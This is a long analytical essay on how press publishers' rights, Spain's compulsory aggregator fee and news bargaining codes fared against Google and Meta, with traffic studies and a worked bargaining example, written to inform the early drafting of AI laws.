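# What press publishers' rights and news bargaining codes teach about writing AI law early

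## How laws that make platforms pay for news work

Since 2013, Germany, Spain, the European Union, Australia and Canada have passed laws meant to make search engines and social networks pay for news. The laws respond to a change in how people reach news. According to *An era of negotiation* (2018), a paper by the economics consultancy Oxera, people at first went straight to a publication's website, or found it through a portal such as Yahoo or MSN, and read the article there. Search engines and social networks then became the starting point for many readers, and much of the advertising money moved to these platforms. Publishers asked governments to help them recover some of it.

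Some platforms paid for news, some removed it from their services, and one of the laws failed in court. These results now interest people outside the newspaper trade because legislators are writing AI laws while the products are still changing. Most of the press laws date from before chatbots began answering questions in place of a list of links, so they are a rare case in which enough time has passed to see how laws written early turned out.

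### Snippets, clicks and who gains

A search engine copies and indexes pages from across the web and answers a query with a list of links. Beside each link it shows a snippet, a few words or lines taken from the page. In *VG Media v Google* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union described Google's snippet as a short text with a thumbnail image, meant to help users judge whether a page is relevant to their search. A news aggregator such as Google News uses software to gather stories from a limited number of sources and lays them out more like a magazine, with snippets that often consist of an article's opening sentences. On a social network, a reader or the newspaper itself posts a link, and the network adds the headline, a picture and perhaps a line of text.

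The opening sentences of a news story usually contain the news, so a snippet can either draw readers to the full article or tell them enough that they don't click. Publishers stress the lost clicks and the advertising that went with them. VoxEU's *ACCC's bargaining code*, a defence by economists of the scheme that Australia's competition regulator designed, argued that Google and Facebook had long filled their pages with publishers' work for free, which helped readers but weakened the economics of publishing. In the University of Houston's *UH Finance Expert Estimates Tech Giants Google and Meta Owe News Publishers*, the finance scholar Haaris Mateen rejected the platforms' usual reply that publishers should be grateful for the traffic.

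Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, made a more careful version of the platforms' argument in its *Propuesta referente a la modificación del artículo 32.2 del Proyecto de Ley* (2014). It pointed out that any publisher can keep a search engine out for free with robots.txt, a small file that tells automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. Publishers choose not to, and many spend heavily to rank higher in search results. The authority took this as a sign that publishers gain from being listed, and it doubted whether anyone could say in advance which side ought to pay the other.

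When a publisher stays in the index instead of opting out through robots.txt, we can infer that it does better listed than absent while its competitors are listed. That is little evidence of whether the terms are fair. But the authority was right that both sides gain, so the dispute is about how to divide the joint gain. Governments have tried four legal instruments to change that division.

### Four legal instruments

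An **exclusive publishers' right** gives a press publisher a right, separate from the author's copyright, over online copying of its publications. Germany's 2013 right was one example, and Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive is another. The publisher can refuse permission or grant it for free, and a platform that doesn't use the content owes nothing.

The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-797/23* (2026), a case that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had brought against Italian rules on payment. A member state may require a platform to negotiate, to disclose the data needed to set a price, and to leave a publisher's visibility unchanged during talks. It may not require payment from a platform that does not use the publications. According to the legal commentary *Italian transposition of press publishers' right may be compatible with EU law*, the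 ruling also means that a state may not reduce the exclusive right to a mere claim to payment. Letting publishers license for free carries a risk. In France, Google used this freedom to impose non-payment across the board, with no possibility of negotiation, according to Copenhagen Business School (2025).

In 2014 Spain gave press publishers an **unwaivable right to payment**. *Reforma de la Ley de Propiedad Intelectual* (2015), a guide by the law firm Clifford Chance, explains that an aggregator needed no permission to show "non-significant fragments" of an article but owed the publisher fair compensation. The money had to go through a collecting society, which licenses rights and collects fees for many rightholders at once. Publishers could not legally refuse the use or the fee, although they could still use robots.txt to block crawlers, and a platform could refuse only by no longer showing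 the fragments. Spain's official gazette published the law on 5 November 2014 (BOE, 2014). Seven years later Spain created an exclusive right on the EU model, by a decree that the law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2021) analysed.

A bargaining code compels platforms to negotiate with news publishers. *Digital platforms and the future of news* (Flew, Iosifidis and colleagues, 2023) treats the Australian and Canadian codes together as a way of regulating relations between the two. In Australia, the government can designate a platform as subject to the code, and the platform must then negotiate in good faith. If talks fail, the two sides go to final-offer arbitration, in which each proposes one figure and a panel must choose between them. This discourages extreme offers, because they make the other side's figure look reasonable. The panel may adjust the offers if neither is in the public interest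 (Sandrini and Somogyi, *News Media Bargaining Codes*, 2023). A designated platform cannot refuse to negotiate or reject the panel's figure, but it can refuse to carry news, which ends its obligations. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Consultation on the News Bargaining Incentive now open* (2026) describes this as the old code's limitation.

Australia's second attempt is a **charge with offset**, a levy on large platforms that shrinks as they sign deals with news businesses. A platform can refuse any particular deal, but it cannot avoid the charge by dropping news. According to the University of Technology Sydney's account of the draft (UTS, 2026), the government is telling platforms to make deals or face a much higher cost, "whether or not you carry news". A publisher can also refuse a deal and may still receive a share of the money the government collects.

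### A bargaining example

The example below uses invented numbers for one platform and one publisher. The platform earns 100 with news and 97 without it. The publisher earns 20 with the platform's traffic and 12 without it. The 97 and the 12 are their no-deal positions, meaning what each earns if negotiations fail.

Together they earn 120 with a deal and 109 without, so a deal creates a gain of 11. Suppose they split that gain equally, the standard assumption when neither side has a special advantage in bargaining. Each should end up 5.5 above its no-deal position: the platform at 102.5, the publisher at 17.5. Since the platform earns only 100 from its own business, the publisher must pay it 2.5. In general the platform's payment is half the difference between what news is worth to the platform and what traffic is worth to the publisher:

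payment = ½ × (3 − 8) = −2.5

The minus sign means the publisher pays the platform. Search engines do not normally charge newspapers for a listing, so the closest real outcome is a free licence. These numbers support the Spanish authority's doubt about the direction of payment.

An exclusive right would let the publisher forbid the platform to show its articles, but the publisher could already refuse through robots.txt. If it refuses, it still earns 12 and the platform still earns 97. Because the right does not change what either side earns without a deal, it does not change the deal they would reach.

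A right to be paid shifts money to publishers, up to a point. Suppose an arbitrator or a compulsory fee obliges the platform to pay 2 for as long as it carries news. The platform keeps 98, more than the 97 it would earn without news, so it continues to carry news and the publisher earns 22. If the payment rises to 5, the platform would keep only 95, so it drops news and the publisher earns 12, which is 8 less than before it had the right to be paid. The platform will not pay more than 3 to carry news, because it loses only 3 by dropping it. Sandrini and Somogyi (2026), in *News media bargaining codes*, reach a similar result in a full model of a social network and a news site competing for advertisers. Above a certain level of compulsory transfer, the platform can credibly threaten to remove news. An unwaivable fee makes this worse, because a publisher who expects the platform to drop news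 cannot prevent it by offering to take less.

The last case replaces the payment with a charge of 5 that the platform owes whether or not it carries news. A deal cancels the charge, and without one the government passes the money to the publisher. Without a deal the platform now has 92 and the publisher 17. A deal still yields 120 in total, a gain of 11. Half of that gain takes the platform to 97.5 and the publisher to 22.5, so the platform pays the publisher 2.5. The charge moved the payment by its full amount, from −2.5 to +2.5, by changing what each side gets without a deal, while the value of news and traffic stayed the same.

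The payment also depends on who receives the charge. If the treasury kept it, the publisher's no-deal position would stay at 12, and the same calculation would give a payment of zero.

A platform's right to stop carrying news matters more than a publisher's right to be paid, because a payment law that lets platforms stop can make them pay at most what stopping would cost them. Meta blocked news in Canada after the country's Online News Act took effect in 2023, according to The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy*.

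### How much would a platform really lose?

That argument depends heavily on the figure of 3, which can be compared with a measurement for one platform. *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content* (Liu, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which Google removed 13,409 news domains from Search, Google News and its Discover feed for 1% of users in eight EU countries from 14 November 2024 to 31 January 2025. In the last four weeks, the number of daily web search users was 0.77% lower than in a control group. Discover lost 5.47% of its daily users and about 2% of its revenue, but it brings in only a modest part of Google's income. Search advertising revenue did not measurably fall, and the estimated change across all Google properties was −0.03%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.49% to +0.43%.

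Based on those figures, the platform's loss is closer to 0 than to 3. But the interval only just includes a loss of half a percent of Google's revenue, which would still be a lot of money to a newspaper.

Google had an obvious interest in the result, and Maher (2025) collected publishers' objections in *Google news revenue research 'self serving', 'pure propaganda' say industry experts*. Thomas Höppner, a lawyer whose firm is helping to bring a UK publishers' claim against Google, argued that the trial only confirmed a monopoly, since users with nowhere else to go put up with worse results. That may well be true, but a company that keeps its users after dropping news, for whatever reason, has little to lose by dropping it if bargaining fails. Höppner's complaint amounts to saying that the no-deal position is unfair, which is an argument for changing it by law.

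David Buttle, formerly of the *Financial Times*, pointed out that nobody told users about the removal, which affects the number. A real withdrawal would make headlines, and some people would leave because of it. News sites based outside the European Economic Area also stayed in the results, which reduced the effect. The trial is therefore decent evidence about a quiet, partial removal over eleven weeks, but weaker evidence about a public, permanent one.

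Estimates from the publishers' side start from the same theory but reach very different results. In *Paying for News*, Holder, Mateen and colleagues (2023) used cooperative bargaining to estimate what Google and Facebook would owe American publishers under a proposed US law. They suggested that 50% of the jointly created value would be a fair split, and arrived at billions of dollars. Both sides could accept an equal split and still disagree almost completely about what platforms owe, because they disagree about how much revenue a platform would lose without news.

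### What the example leaves out

The example's largest omission is that there are many publishers. For a platform, one publisher's news is easy to replace. In the data used for *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026), a design for a market in which AI services would buy news, an average of 22.4 publishers carried each cited block of news, and only one had originated it. A platform therefore loses almost nothing if one publisher leaves, but loses the full 3 if all of them leave together. Replacing 3 with 0 in the example raises what the lone publisher pays from 2.5 to 4. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026), a model of how AI search erodes the supply of open web pages, bases its case for collective bargaining on the same asymmetry. Having many publishers also complicates the charge, because a publisher that turns down a deal gets back only part of what the government collects.

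A search engine that visibly lacks the day's news may also look broken or vindictive, and the damage to its reputation might not show up in ten weeks of advertising revenue.

The example also leaves out the political pressure that platforms and governments put on each other. Facebook removed news in Australia for about a week in February 2021, while the bargaining code was before Parliament, and restored it once the government agreed to amendments, as the News Media Coalition's *Australia leads in forcing big tech to help fund the news sector* (2026) recounts. The company was bargaining with publishers and also with a legislature that could change the rules partway through.

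### What "drafting early" means

Drafting early means fixing in statute a technical form, a list of covered services or a price while these are still changing.

Article 15, for example, exempts hyperlinks and "very short extracts", the technical form in which search engines presented news in 2019. In the directive's preamble, the European Union (2019) wrote that such extracts might not undermine publishers' investments, but that courts should not interpret the exemption so broadly that the right becomes ineffective. It did not specify how long these extracts could be.

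A recent Australian charge is the clearest example of a law that lists the services it covers. Johnson Winter Slattery's *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026) explains that the charge does not cover search services that rely solely or primarily on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but does cover those that merely use them to summarise results. Someone will have to decide when a service that uses these models for summaries has started to rely primarily on them.

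It is hard to set the right price. According to IBFD's *Australia passes law to levy tech giants that fail to pay* (2026), the Australian rate went from 2.25% to 2.5% to 2.75% between April and August 2026, before anyone had paid it. In 2014, the CNMC had warned against setting either the amount or the direction of payment in advance, because publishers' interests differ and a single publisher's interests change as it grows.

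Many failures have nothing to do with timing. The German right became unenforceable because the government had not notified the draft to the European Commission, and that omission would have had the same effect in any year. The exit problem does not depend on timing either. The bargaining example involves only four earnings figures and no technology, so a platform that loses 3 by leaving could do so in 2013 or 2026.

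A law's wording matters as much as its date. Article 15 takes its two core rights, reproduction and making available to the public, from a 2001 directive. The CNMC estimates that about 460 million people used the internet that year, compared with 2.9 billion in March 2014. The two terms describe acts rather than products, and they have aged better than the exemption for very short extracts probably will.

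The table lists the laws in order. The dates for the newest come from *News bargaining incentive*, a notice by the Australian Taxation Office.

| Date | Law | Instrument | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2013, in force 1 August 2013 | Germany: publishers' right in the Copyright Act | Exclusive publishers' right | CJEU |
| 5 November 2014 (publication) | Spain: Law 21/2014 | Unwaivable right to payment | BOE |
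| 17 April 2019 | European Union: Directive 2019/790, Article 15 | Exclusive publishers' right | European Union |
| March 2021 | Australia: News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code | Bargaining code | Sandrini and Somogyi |
| 2021 | Spain: Royal Decree-Law 24/2021 | Exclusive publishers' right | Gómez-Acebo & Pombo |
| 2023 | Canada: Online News Act | Bargaining code | The Daily Aus |
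| 27 August 2026, applying from the 2025–26 financial year | Australia: News Bargaining Incentive | Charge with offset | ATO |

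## Germany's publishers' right, 2013 to 2019

Germany legislated first, adding three sections to its Copyright Act with effect from 1 August 2013. The CJEU reproduced them in English in its 2019 judgment. Section 87f gave newspaper and magazine publishers the exclusive right to make their publications, in whole or in part, available to the public for commercial purposes, except for "individual words or very short text excerpts". Under section 87g, the right lasted one year from publication and could be transferred. It applied only to commercial search engines and commercial services that "similarly publish content", which in practice meant news aggregators. Section 87h entitled authors to an equitable share of the income from the right.

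In the bill it sent to parliament, *Entwurf eines Siebenten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Urheberrechtsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2012), the government said it wanted press publishers to be no worse off online than other businesses that bring works to the public. *Siebtes Urheberrechtsänderungsgesetz*, a side-by-side comparison of the drafts, shows that the first draft covered any commercial use, the second covered only search engines, and the third added similar services. The exception for single words and very short excerpts appears only in the final version, which came from parliament's legal affairs committee.

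### How many words?

The committee wanted search engines to be able to describe what they link to. According to a later arbitration decision by the German patent office (DPMA, 2015), the committee had in mind a 2010 Federal Court of Justice ruling, which held that anyone who puts pictures online without blocking search engines consents to thumbnails in the results. The committee looked for an equivalent for text but never specified its length. The government of the day left the courts to decide which services needed a licence, as two opposition parties complained in a bill to repeal the law (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Aufhebung des Achten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Urheberrechtsgesetzes*, 2014).

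The table compares the limits that came up in the arbitration with two from legal scholars, which the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) collected in *Veröffentlichung kurzer Textabschnitte aus Pressetexten* (2019).

| Who proposed it | What a search engine could show without a licence |
|---|---|
| VG Media, the publishers' collecting society | Headlines of up to six words |
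| Schippan, a legal scholar | Five to eight words |
| The patent office's arbitration board | Seven words |
| Graef, a legal scholar | Well under 10% of the publication |
| Google | Anything under 350 characters |

VG Media put the length of an ordinary search snippet at 20 or 30 words, including the headline. Nearly every snippet would have needed a licence under a limit of six or seven words, and almost none would have under Google's limit.

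The board reasoned that the German word for the excerpts, *kleinste*, means "smallest", which is stricter than "very small". It also refused to exempt excerpts of customary length, because Google was so dominant that its own format set the custom, and the exemption would have left the law with nothing to regulate. And because software assembles search results, Google could comply only with a limit expressed as a number. The choice of seven is harder to defend. The board based it on how courts had interpreted the word "individual" in other parts of the Copyright Act, such as the rules on quotation and private copying.

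Snippets were already familiar by 2013, and the committee had a court ruling on the most similar technology. It still left open how long a snippet could be, and proceedings from 2014 to 2019 never produced a binding answer.

### From a tariff to a free licence

Google responded by requiring publishers to confirm that they agreed to appear in Google News free of charge. The arbitration board found that this condition applied from the day the right took effect. Most publishers agreed, including Axel Springer, Burda and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ).

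Under the thumbnail ruling, a publisher who did nothing was treated as having consented. The board declined to apply that rule to press text, so a search engine now had to ask permission first. A company of Google's size can write to every publisher in the country, but a small aggregator may find it easier to drop the sources. Rivva, a German news aggregator, immediately removed 650 local papers, magazines and blogs.

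In spring 2014 VG Media, which also managed rights for television and radio stations, asked Google to negotiate a licence, and Google refused. In June VG Media published a tariff of up to 11% of the gross revenue, including foreign revenue, that a search engine or aggregator earned directly or indirectly from showing excerpts. It started from 10%, which it called the accepted guideline in copyright, and raised the rate partly because snippets might replace visits to publishers' own sites. It would charge the full rate once it represented all the press titles in the country's main audience measurement, and asked for about 6% until then. Google told the board that the proper rate was zero because publishers gained far more from being listed than search engines gained from listing them.

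VG Media took Google, Yahoo and 1&1, a German internet company, to arbitration. In August 2014 the web portals GMX, Web.de and T-Online stopped showing results from VG Media's members. Google kept listing them, but on 1 October it announced that it would cut their entries to a headline and a link, as *Google removes news snippets in Germany legal fight* (2014) reported. Publishers who consented to free use would keep their snippets.

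VG Media represented around 200 publishers, but several of the best-known titles had stayed out. *Goethe's Ghost* (2014), a technology-industry blog post from the Disruptive Competition Project that is hostile to the law, lists FAZ, *Der Spiegel*, *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and *Die Zeit*. Readers would still have found the day's news on Google, with snippets, from papers that competed with VG Media's members. Before the end of October, most of the members had given Google a free licence, which they called revocable and blamed on Google's "overwhelming market power", according to PYMNTS.

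Axel Springer, Germany's largest news publisher, held out with four titles, which International Business Times lists as *Die Welt*, *Computer Bild*, *Sport Bild* and *Auto Bild*. It gave in after two weeks. Traffic from Google search had fallen by 40% and traffic from Google News by 80%, according to Dunya News' *Germany's top publisher bows to Google in news licensing row*. Axel Springer's chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, said the company would have shot itself out of the market if it had persisted, according to domain-b's *Axel Springer backtracks over content on Google from its articles* (2014).

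These are Springer's own figures, covering four titles over two weeks, and the company had some reason to publicise a large loss while it was accusing Google of profiting from its work. Still, Springer gave up a fee it badly wanted, which is hard to explain unless the loss was real. Google had kept Springer's headlines and links in the results throughout, so the loss came from removing a few lines of text and a picture while rivals kept theirs. Economists have since examined the German opt-in with data from many more newspapers.

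### The competition authority's answer

VG Media complained to Germany's competition authority, the Federal Cartel Office (Bundeskartellamt), which decided in September 2015 not to open formal proceedings. Its president, Andreas Mundt, explained in a statement that a company with Google's market position needs an objective justification for any change to its results that goes beyond relevance to the query. Google had one because it risked a claim for damages if it went on showing snippets, and competition law could not oblige even a dominant firm to run such a considerable risk while the legal position was unclear. Germany's account of the case in the OECD's *News Media and Digital Platforms* (2021) adds that the publishers' right created no duty to make a contract, which left Google free not to buy a licence.

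The Office relied on legal uncertainty, much of which arose because the exception didn't specify how long a "very short" excerpt could be. With a clear word limit, Google could have shown snippets up to the limit without risk, and it would have found cutting them below it harder to justify. The vague wording therefore helped Google, the company the law was meant to charge.

Mundt also warned that removing individual publishers from Google's results completely could break competition law. In the German version of the statement, which Leistungsschutzrecht.info's *Bundeskartellamt erteilt VG Media nächste Abfuhr* (2015) reproduces, he tied this to the ban on discrimination. The warning depended on Google's strength in the market, so it hardly applied to smaller portals such as GMX, which had already removed publishers completely.

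In February 2016 the Berlin Regional Court rejected a claim by 41 publishers that Google had abused its market dominance, reasoning that a duty to pay for indexing would upset a balanced system. Nordemann (2016), a lawyer who had written an expert opinion for the publishers, disagreed in *Germany's publishers take on Google*. He accepted that Google could stop showing press content, or shorten it until the right no longer covered it. But he argued that Google could not use its dominance to get publishers' consent without paying, because parliament had created the right so that they could charge.

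That distinction makes little difference in practice. If Google may lawfully drop the snippets, a publisher who wants them back is in a weak position to charge for them. Nordemann's argument about competition was stronger. Google's rivals lacked the power to demand free consent, so a right aimed at Google could end up costing only those rivals money. The publishers' appeal was still pending when the right collapsed.

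### What the right earned

Two weeks after the Cartel Office's decision, the arbitration board rejected VG Media's tariff. It accepted that a tariff could apply to snippets longer than seven words. But VG Media wanted a share of everything the search engine earned in Germany, without connecting that revenue to the excerpts, and left the search engine to prove which income was unrelated. The board suggested a flat or minimum fee instead, possibly a lower one. It also remarked that the government's bill contained no forecast of revenue from the right, and that when one side has a right to forbid something, the natural result is that the other side stops doing it.

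*Decision regarding ancillary copyright law*, by VG Media's lawyers at Raue, presented this as confirmation that search engines had to pay and that only the amount was left open. *More evidence from Germany*, by Communia, which campaigns for the public domain, called the law a failure. The lawyers had a point about the principle, but by then VG Media's claim against Google covered only August 2013 to 22 October 2014, before the free licence. The board had also rejected the part about Google News because the publishers had consented.

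In 2017, VG Media earned about €30,000 from the right, or 0.07% of its €43 million turnover, against millions in legal fees, according to CREATe's *German support of press publishers' right described as "incomprehensible"* (2018). Leistungsschutzrecht.info, a campaign site against the law, later put VG Media's total legal costs at €10 million or more in *ECJ rules German ancillary copyright for press publishers to be ineffective!* (2019). The income figure covers one year and the costs cover the whole dispute, but even six years of income at the 2017 level would have brought in only €180,000, less than 2% of those costs.

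The same site reports that many small search engines and aggregators cut back or closed because they could not afford the licence fees or a lawsuit. It does not say how many, and the documented cases are Rivva and the portals. The repeal bill made the same complaint in 2014 and pointed out that the publishers waived their fee only for the company that sent them the most readers.

### The missing notification

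VG Media had also sued Google for damages in the Berlin Regional Court. The court thought the claim was at least partly justified, but in May 2017 it asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the law was enforceable. A 1998 EU directive required member states to send the European Commission drafts of any "technical regulation" before adopting it, and Germany had not sent a draft of this law.

The term "technical regulation" suggests product standards, but it also covers rules "specifically aimed" at information society services, which are normally provided for pay, at a distance, by electronic means and at the user's individual request. Rules that affect such services only incidentally are not covered. The CJEU found that search engines clearly qualified as information society services. Section 87g named them, and the German government had told the judges that the amendment at first concerned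 search engines specifically. The rule still counted as a technical regulation even though its wording could also reach services provided on paper and it formed part of copyright law. On 12 September 2019 the Court held that Germany should have notified the European Commission of the draft. Under the Court's settled case law, a private company can rely on that omission against another private party, so Google could disregard the right as far back as August 2013. Publishers had only ordinary copyright until Germany's second right took effect in June 2021.

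Narrowing the law to search engines and similar services had made this worse, because it could no longer pass as a general copyright rule that affected search engines incidentally. The first draft, which applied to every commercial user, might have passed as one, though the Court also looked at a law's purpose and might have found that the draft was aimed at search engines anyway.

Why Germany did not notify the Commission is disputed. Leistungsschutzrecht.info, citing internal ministry emails, reports that the Commission had pointed to a possible duty to notify, and that the economics ministry wanted to comply but the justice ministry refused so that the law could pass before the 2013 elections. Wolters Kluwer's *VG Media/Google*, a legal commentary, notes that the German government, other member states and the Commission itself did not consider notification necessary. Both accounts can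 be true, since an official may raise a risk that the institution later argues against in court. If the emails are as described, the cause was haste before an election rather than legislating before a technology had settled.

### National rules for online AI services

The notification duty lasted longer than the German law. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment in Case C-299/17* (2019), Directive 2015/1535 replaced the 1998 directive in October 2015 and also covers rules on information society services. A chatbot that answers a typed question over the internet fits the definition of such a service about as well as a search engine does. Many people use chatbots for free, but that is unlikely to matter, since they don't pay for search either.

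A member state that passed its own law making chatbot providers pay for news, or label their answers, would therefore probably have to notify the draft, even if the rule were in its copyright act. A general rule that also covered chatbots might not need notification. Google argued before the arbitration board that a government cannot fix a failure to notify after a law has passed, because notification exists to let the Commission and other states object beforehand. Publishers relying on an unnotified AI law might learn of the defect only when the company they sued raised it, after years of legal bills.

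## Spain's compulsory fee and the closure of Google News

In the autumn of 2014, while German publishers were giving Google free licences, Spain passed a law that ruled them out by requiring news aggregators to pay a fee that publishers could not waive. CEDRO, the Spanish collecting society for reprographic rights, claimed the fee, which people called the "Google tax".

### Closing the German gap

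German publishers had the right to refuse Google permission, so they could also grant it for free. In Spain, aggregators needed no permission, but they owed the fee even if a publisher wanted to waive it. Google also could not negotiate with newspapers individually, because it had to pay the fee through the collecting society CEDRO.

The government sent the clause to parliament in February 2014, about six months after Google had collected free consents from most German publishers. CNMC, the competition authority, noted those consents in its report on the bill that May. The clause prevented Google from using free consents to avoid paying in Spain, as it had in Germany, whether or not the drafters had Germany in mind.

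The fee did not cover photographs, which still needed permission. Search tools owed nothing if they had no commercial purpose of their own, showed only what was indispensable to answer a user's query, and linked to the source, according to the text reproduced in CNMC's *Google Derechos Conexos* (2025). Google Search sells advertising, so it is not clear that it qualified.

The government added the fee after the advisory bodies had finished reviewing the bill, so the competition authority examined it on its own initiative. It advised that publishers should always be able to waive the payment, since some saw aggregation as good for them and some already let others distribute their work for free. It also warned that new aggregators would face a cost that established ones had not faced while they were growing. Parliament kept the wording despite this advice.

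### Payment or exit

Google closed Google News in Spain on 16 December 2014, sixteen days before the fee took effect. It argued that the service would not be profitable under the new rule, according to *News aggregators and the reform of the copyright legislation in Europe*, a VoxEU column by the economists Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil. Yahoo and Bing News later followed.

The law firm ECIJA (2022) blames the closure on compulsory collecting, which stopped aggregators negotiating with individual publishers. That is probably only part of the explanation. Individual talks would have kept Google News in Spain only if they could have led to a price Google would accept. In Germany that price was zero, which Spain's unwaivable right ruled out. Google might have kept the service running with only headlines, as it had just done for VG Media's members, but no Spanish court had yet decided whether a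 headline counted as a fragment.

Google also lost little by leaving. It closed one service, and its ordinary search engine went on listing Spanish news with a headline and a few words of text. In the earlier bargaining example, a platform had to drop all news to escape a payment. In Spain, Google escaped by dropping only the part that most clearly triggered the fee, which reduced its loss and therefore the most it would have paid.

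### Visits to Spanish news sites

The closure was useful to economists because Google News vanished from one country and stayed open in its neighbours. Calzada and Gil (2020), in *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, took daily visits to 50 Spanish news sites from the web-traffic firm SimilarWeb and compared them with visits to French and Italian sites over the same period. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison countries from the change in Spain:

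effect = (Spain after − Spain before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

In an invented example, if visits fell 9% in Spain and rose 2% in Italy, the method would give an estimated effect of the closure of about −11%. This assumes that, without the closure, visits to Spanish sites would have changed by the same percentage as visits to Italian sites.

Calzada and Gil estimated that the closure cut visits to Spanish news sites by between 8% and 14%, with the loss growing over the first six weeks. Their 2016 working paper had put the fall at 11%, according to its entry in the Copyright Evidence database, *Calzada and Gil (2016)*. Infojustice's summary of the working paper describes a comparison with French and German sites. Germany was a poor comparison because Google had changed its listings there two months before it closed the Spanish service, but the estimate barely changed when the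 comparison was with France and Italy.

In the published results, sports and regional outlets lost the most traffic, national outlets lost little, and business papers had no measurable loss. The working paper had found a larger loss at sports sites than at regional and national ones, so the ranking by type of outlet is less certain than the total loss. Advertising revenue also fell, though less on front pages than on the article pages where Google News had sent readers.

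The same research covered the German opt-in of October 2014, when Google shortened its entries for publishers that had not agreed to free use. Calzada and Gil found no significant change in visits across all the outlets that stayed out. Axel Springer's outlets lost 7% of their visits. Springer reported falls of 40% and 80%, but it counted only readers who arrived from Google search and Google News, so both sets of figures can be right. According to Smith School of Business' *A Google Tax May Be a Bad Idea After All*, some of Springer's lost visits went to competitors that had opted in. Visits also fell in Spain, although publishers there could not have lost them this way, because Google News closed for all of them at once.

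### Following individual readers

In *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021) studied the same event using browsing records from Microsoft product users who had agreed to share their data. Their sample included about 158,000 active desktop users in Spain between October 2014 and March 2015.

People who use Google News may like news more than other people do, so comparing them with everyone else would mislead. The economists therefore paired each Google News user with a non-user who read the same amount and kind of news after 7 January 2015, when neither had Google News. They reasoned that two people who behave alike under the same conditions have the same appetite for news, so any gap between them before the closure must come from Google News. They also tried the usual method, matching people before an event and comparing them afterwards, and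 got similar results.

The procedure produced 2,317 pairs. Before the closure, the Google News users had read 19.7% more news pages than their partners, counting the pages of Google News itself, and 9.6% more pages on publishers' own sites. The economists concluded that the closure reduced these users' news reading by about 20% and their page views at publishers by about 10%.

The effect depended heavily on a publisher's size. The table shows how much more Google News users read than their partners while the service was open.

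| Publishers | All pages | Articles | Home pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 largest | +2.2% (not significant) | +20.1% | −13.7% |
| All others | +26.3% | +44.6% | +4.6% (not significant) |

Google News had thus sent readers of the large newspapers to individual articles and away from home pages, where newspapers earn much more from advertising. The large newspapers had a real grievance even though their total traffic hardly changed. Small publishers gained article readers and lost no measurable home-page traffic, so they had no such grievance. According to Athey and colleagues, mainly the larger newspapers had pressed for the reform.

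Reading of new stories on subjects that people's favourite sites gave little coverage fell by almost 70%. Reading of older stories on well-covered subjects fell by less than 20%, presumably because people could easily find those stories elsewhere.

Microsoft Research supported the study, and Microsoft ran Bing News, which the fee also affected. The data exclude phones, cover only a few weeks on either side of the closure, and come only from users of Microsoft products, who accounted for less than half of news browsing on PCs. The economists leave open whether the closure was bad for journalism, since small sites may add original reporting or may mostly copy what larger papers have paid for.

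### Do the two studies agree?

Athey and colleagues call the 11% in Calzada and Gil's working paper almost identical to their own 10%. But the 10% is a fall in reading by people who had used Google News, while Calzada and Gil measured visits by everybody. If Google News users did half of all news reading in Spain, a 10% fall in their reading would lower the total by only 5%.

The studies also disagree about direct visits to news sites. Calzada and Gil found fewer after the closure, and suggested that aggregators remind people that an outlet exists. In Microsoft's data, Google News users relied more on direct visits after the service closed. Both discrepancies could be explained by an unrelated dip in Spanish traffic that winter, or by Google News mattering much more on phones than on desktop computers.

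The evidence of a loss, and of a larger loss at smaller outlets, is fairly strong because it comes from two separate datasets. The size of the loss for the Spanish press as a whole is less certain, and 8% to 14% looks high.

### The publishers' counter-evidence

The News Media Alliance, a trade body for American publishers, argued in 2019 that any loss had been "low and temporary" (*Google News Shutdown in Spain Was Not as Bad as Google …*). It found that monthly unique visitors to eight Spanish news sites were stable or rising from 2014 to 2019. El País, for example, went from 8.5 million in October 2014 to 16.6 million in December 2015.

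These figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how many visitors El País would have had if Google News had stayed open. If it would have reached 18 million, the closure reduced its audience by 1.4 million in a year of spectacular growth. Spain also held a general election in December 2015, when people read more political news. Unique visitors are a crude measure too, because a reader who comes twenty times a month counts the same as one who comes once. El País is one of the country's largest newspapers, and both academic studies found little or no loss in total traffic for that group, so its growth doesn't contradict either study.

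The Alliance's better argument was that Google News replaced visits to home pages, which are worth more to a publisher than clicks on single articles. Athey and colleagues did find this replacement for the large papers. But if the gain from home pages had outweighed the loss from articles, advertising revenue should have held up after the closure, and Calzada and Gil found that it fell.

The Alliance also cited a European Commission survey in which 47% of people who get news through aggregators, social networks or search engines said they do not click through to the articles. That supports the publishers' complaint that excerpts can satisfy a reader, but it does not show how many of those readers would otherwise have gone to a newspaper's site. The closure of Google News in Spain tested this, and smaller publishers did not get those readers back.

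### What the fee collected

No aggregator paid the fee for the first two years. In June 2017 CEDRO (2017) announced an agreement with Upday, a German news app that had just launched in Spain, and called Upday the first aggregator in the country to pay. Upday belonged to Axel Springer, the publisher that had held out longest against Google in Germany. Squid, another news app, paid later.

The tariff was €0.00029203 for each article that a user clicked on, or about €292 per million clicks. To justify it, CEDRO used two surveys, of 411 and 1,257 people, to estimate how many page views publishers lost when readers were satisfied with the excerpt, and valued those views at advertising prices. The fee was meant to compensate publishers for readers who didn't click, but CEDRO charged it per click, so an aggregator owed more when it sent a newspaper more readers.

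CEDRO also pursued Google over Discover, a feed of suggested articles that Google introduced on phones in December 2016, two years after it had closed Google News. CEDRO asked for €1.11 million for 3.8 billion clicks between March 2019 and April 2020, plus further sums for other periods and outlets. Google refused. The Juzgado de lo Mercantil nº 16, a commercial court in Madrid, dismissed the claim in *Sentencia 208/2021* (2021) and ordered CEDRO to pay the costs, though CEDRO could still appeal.

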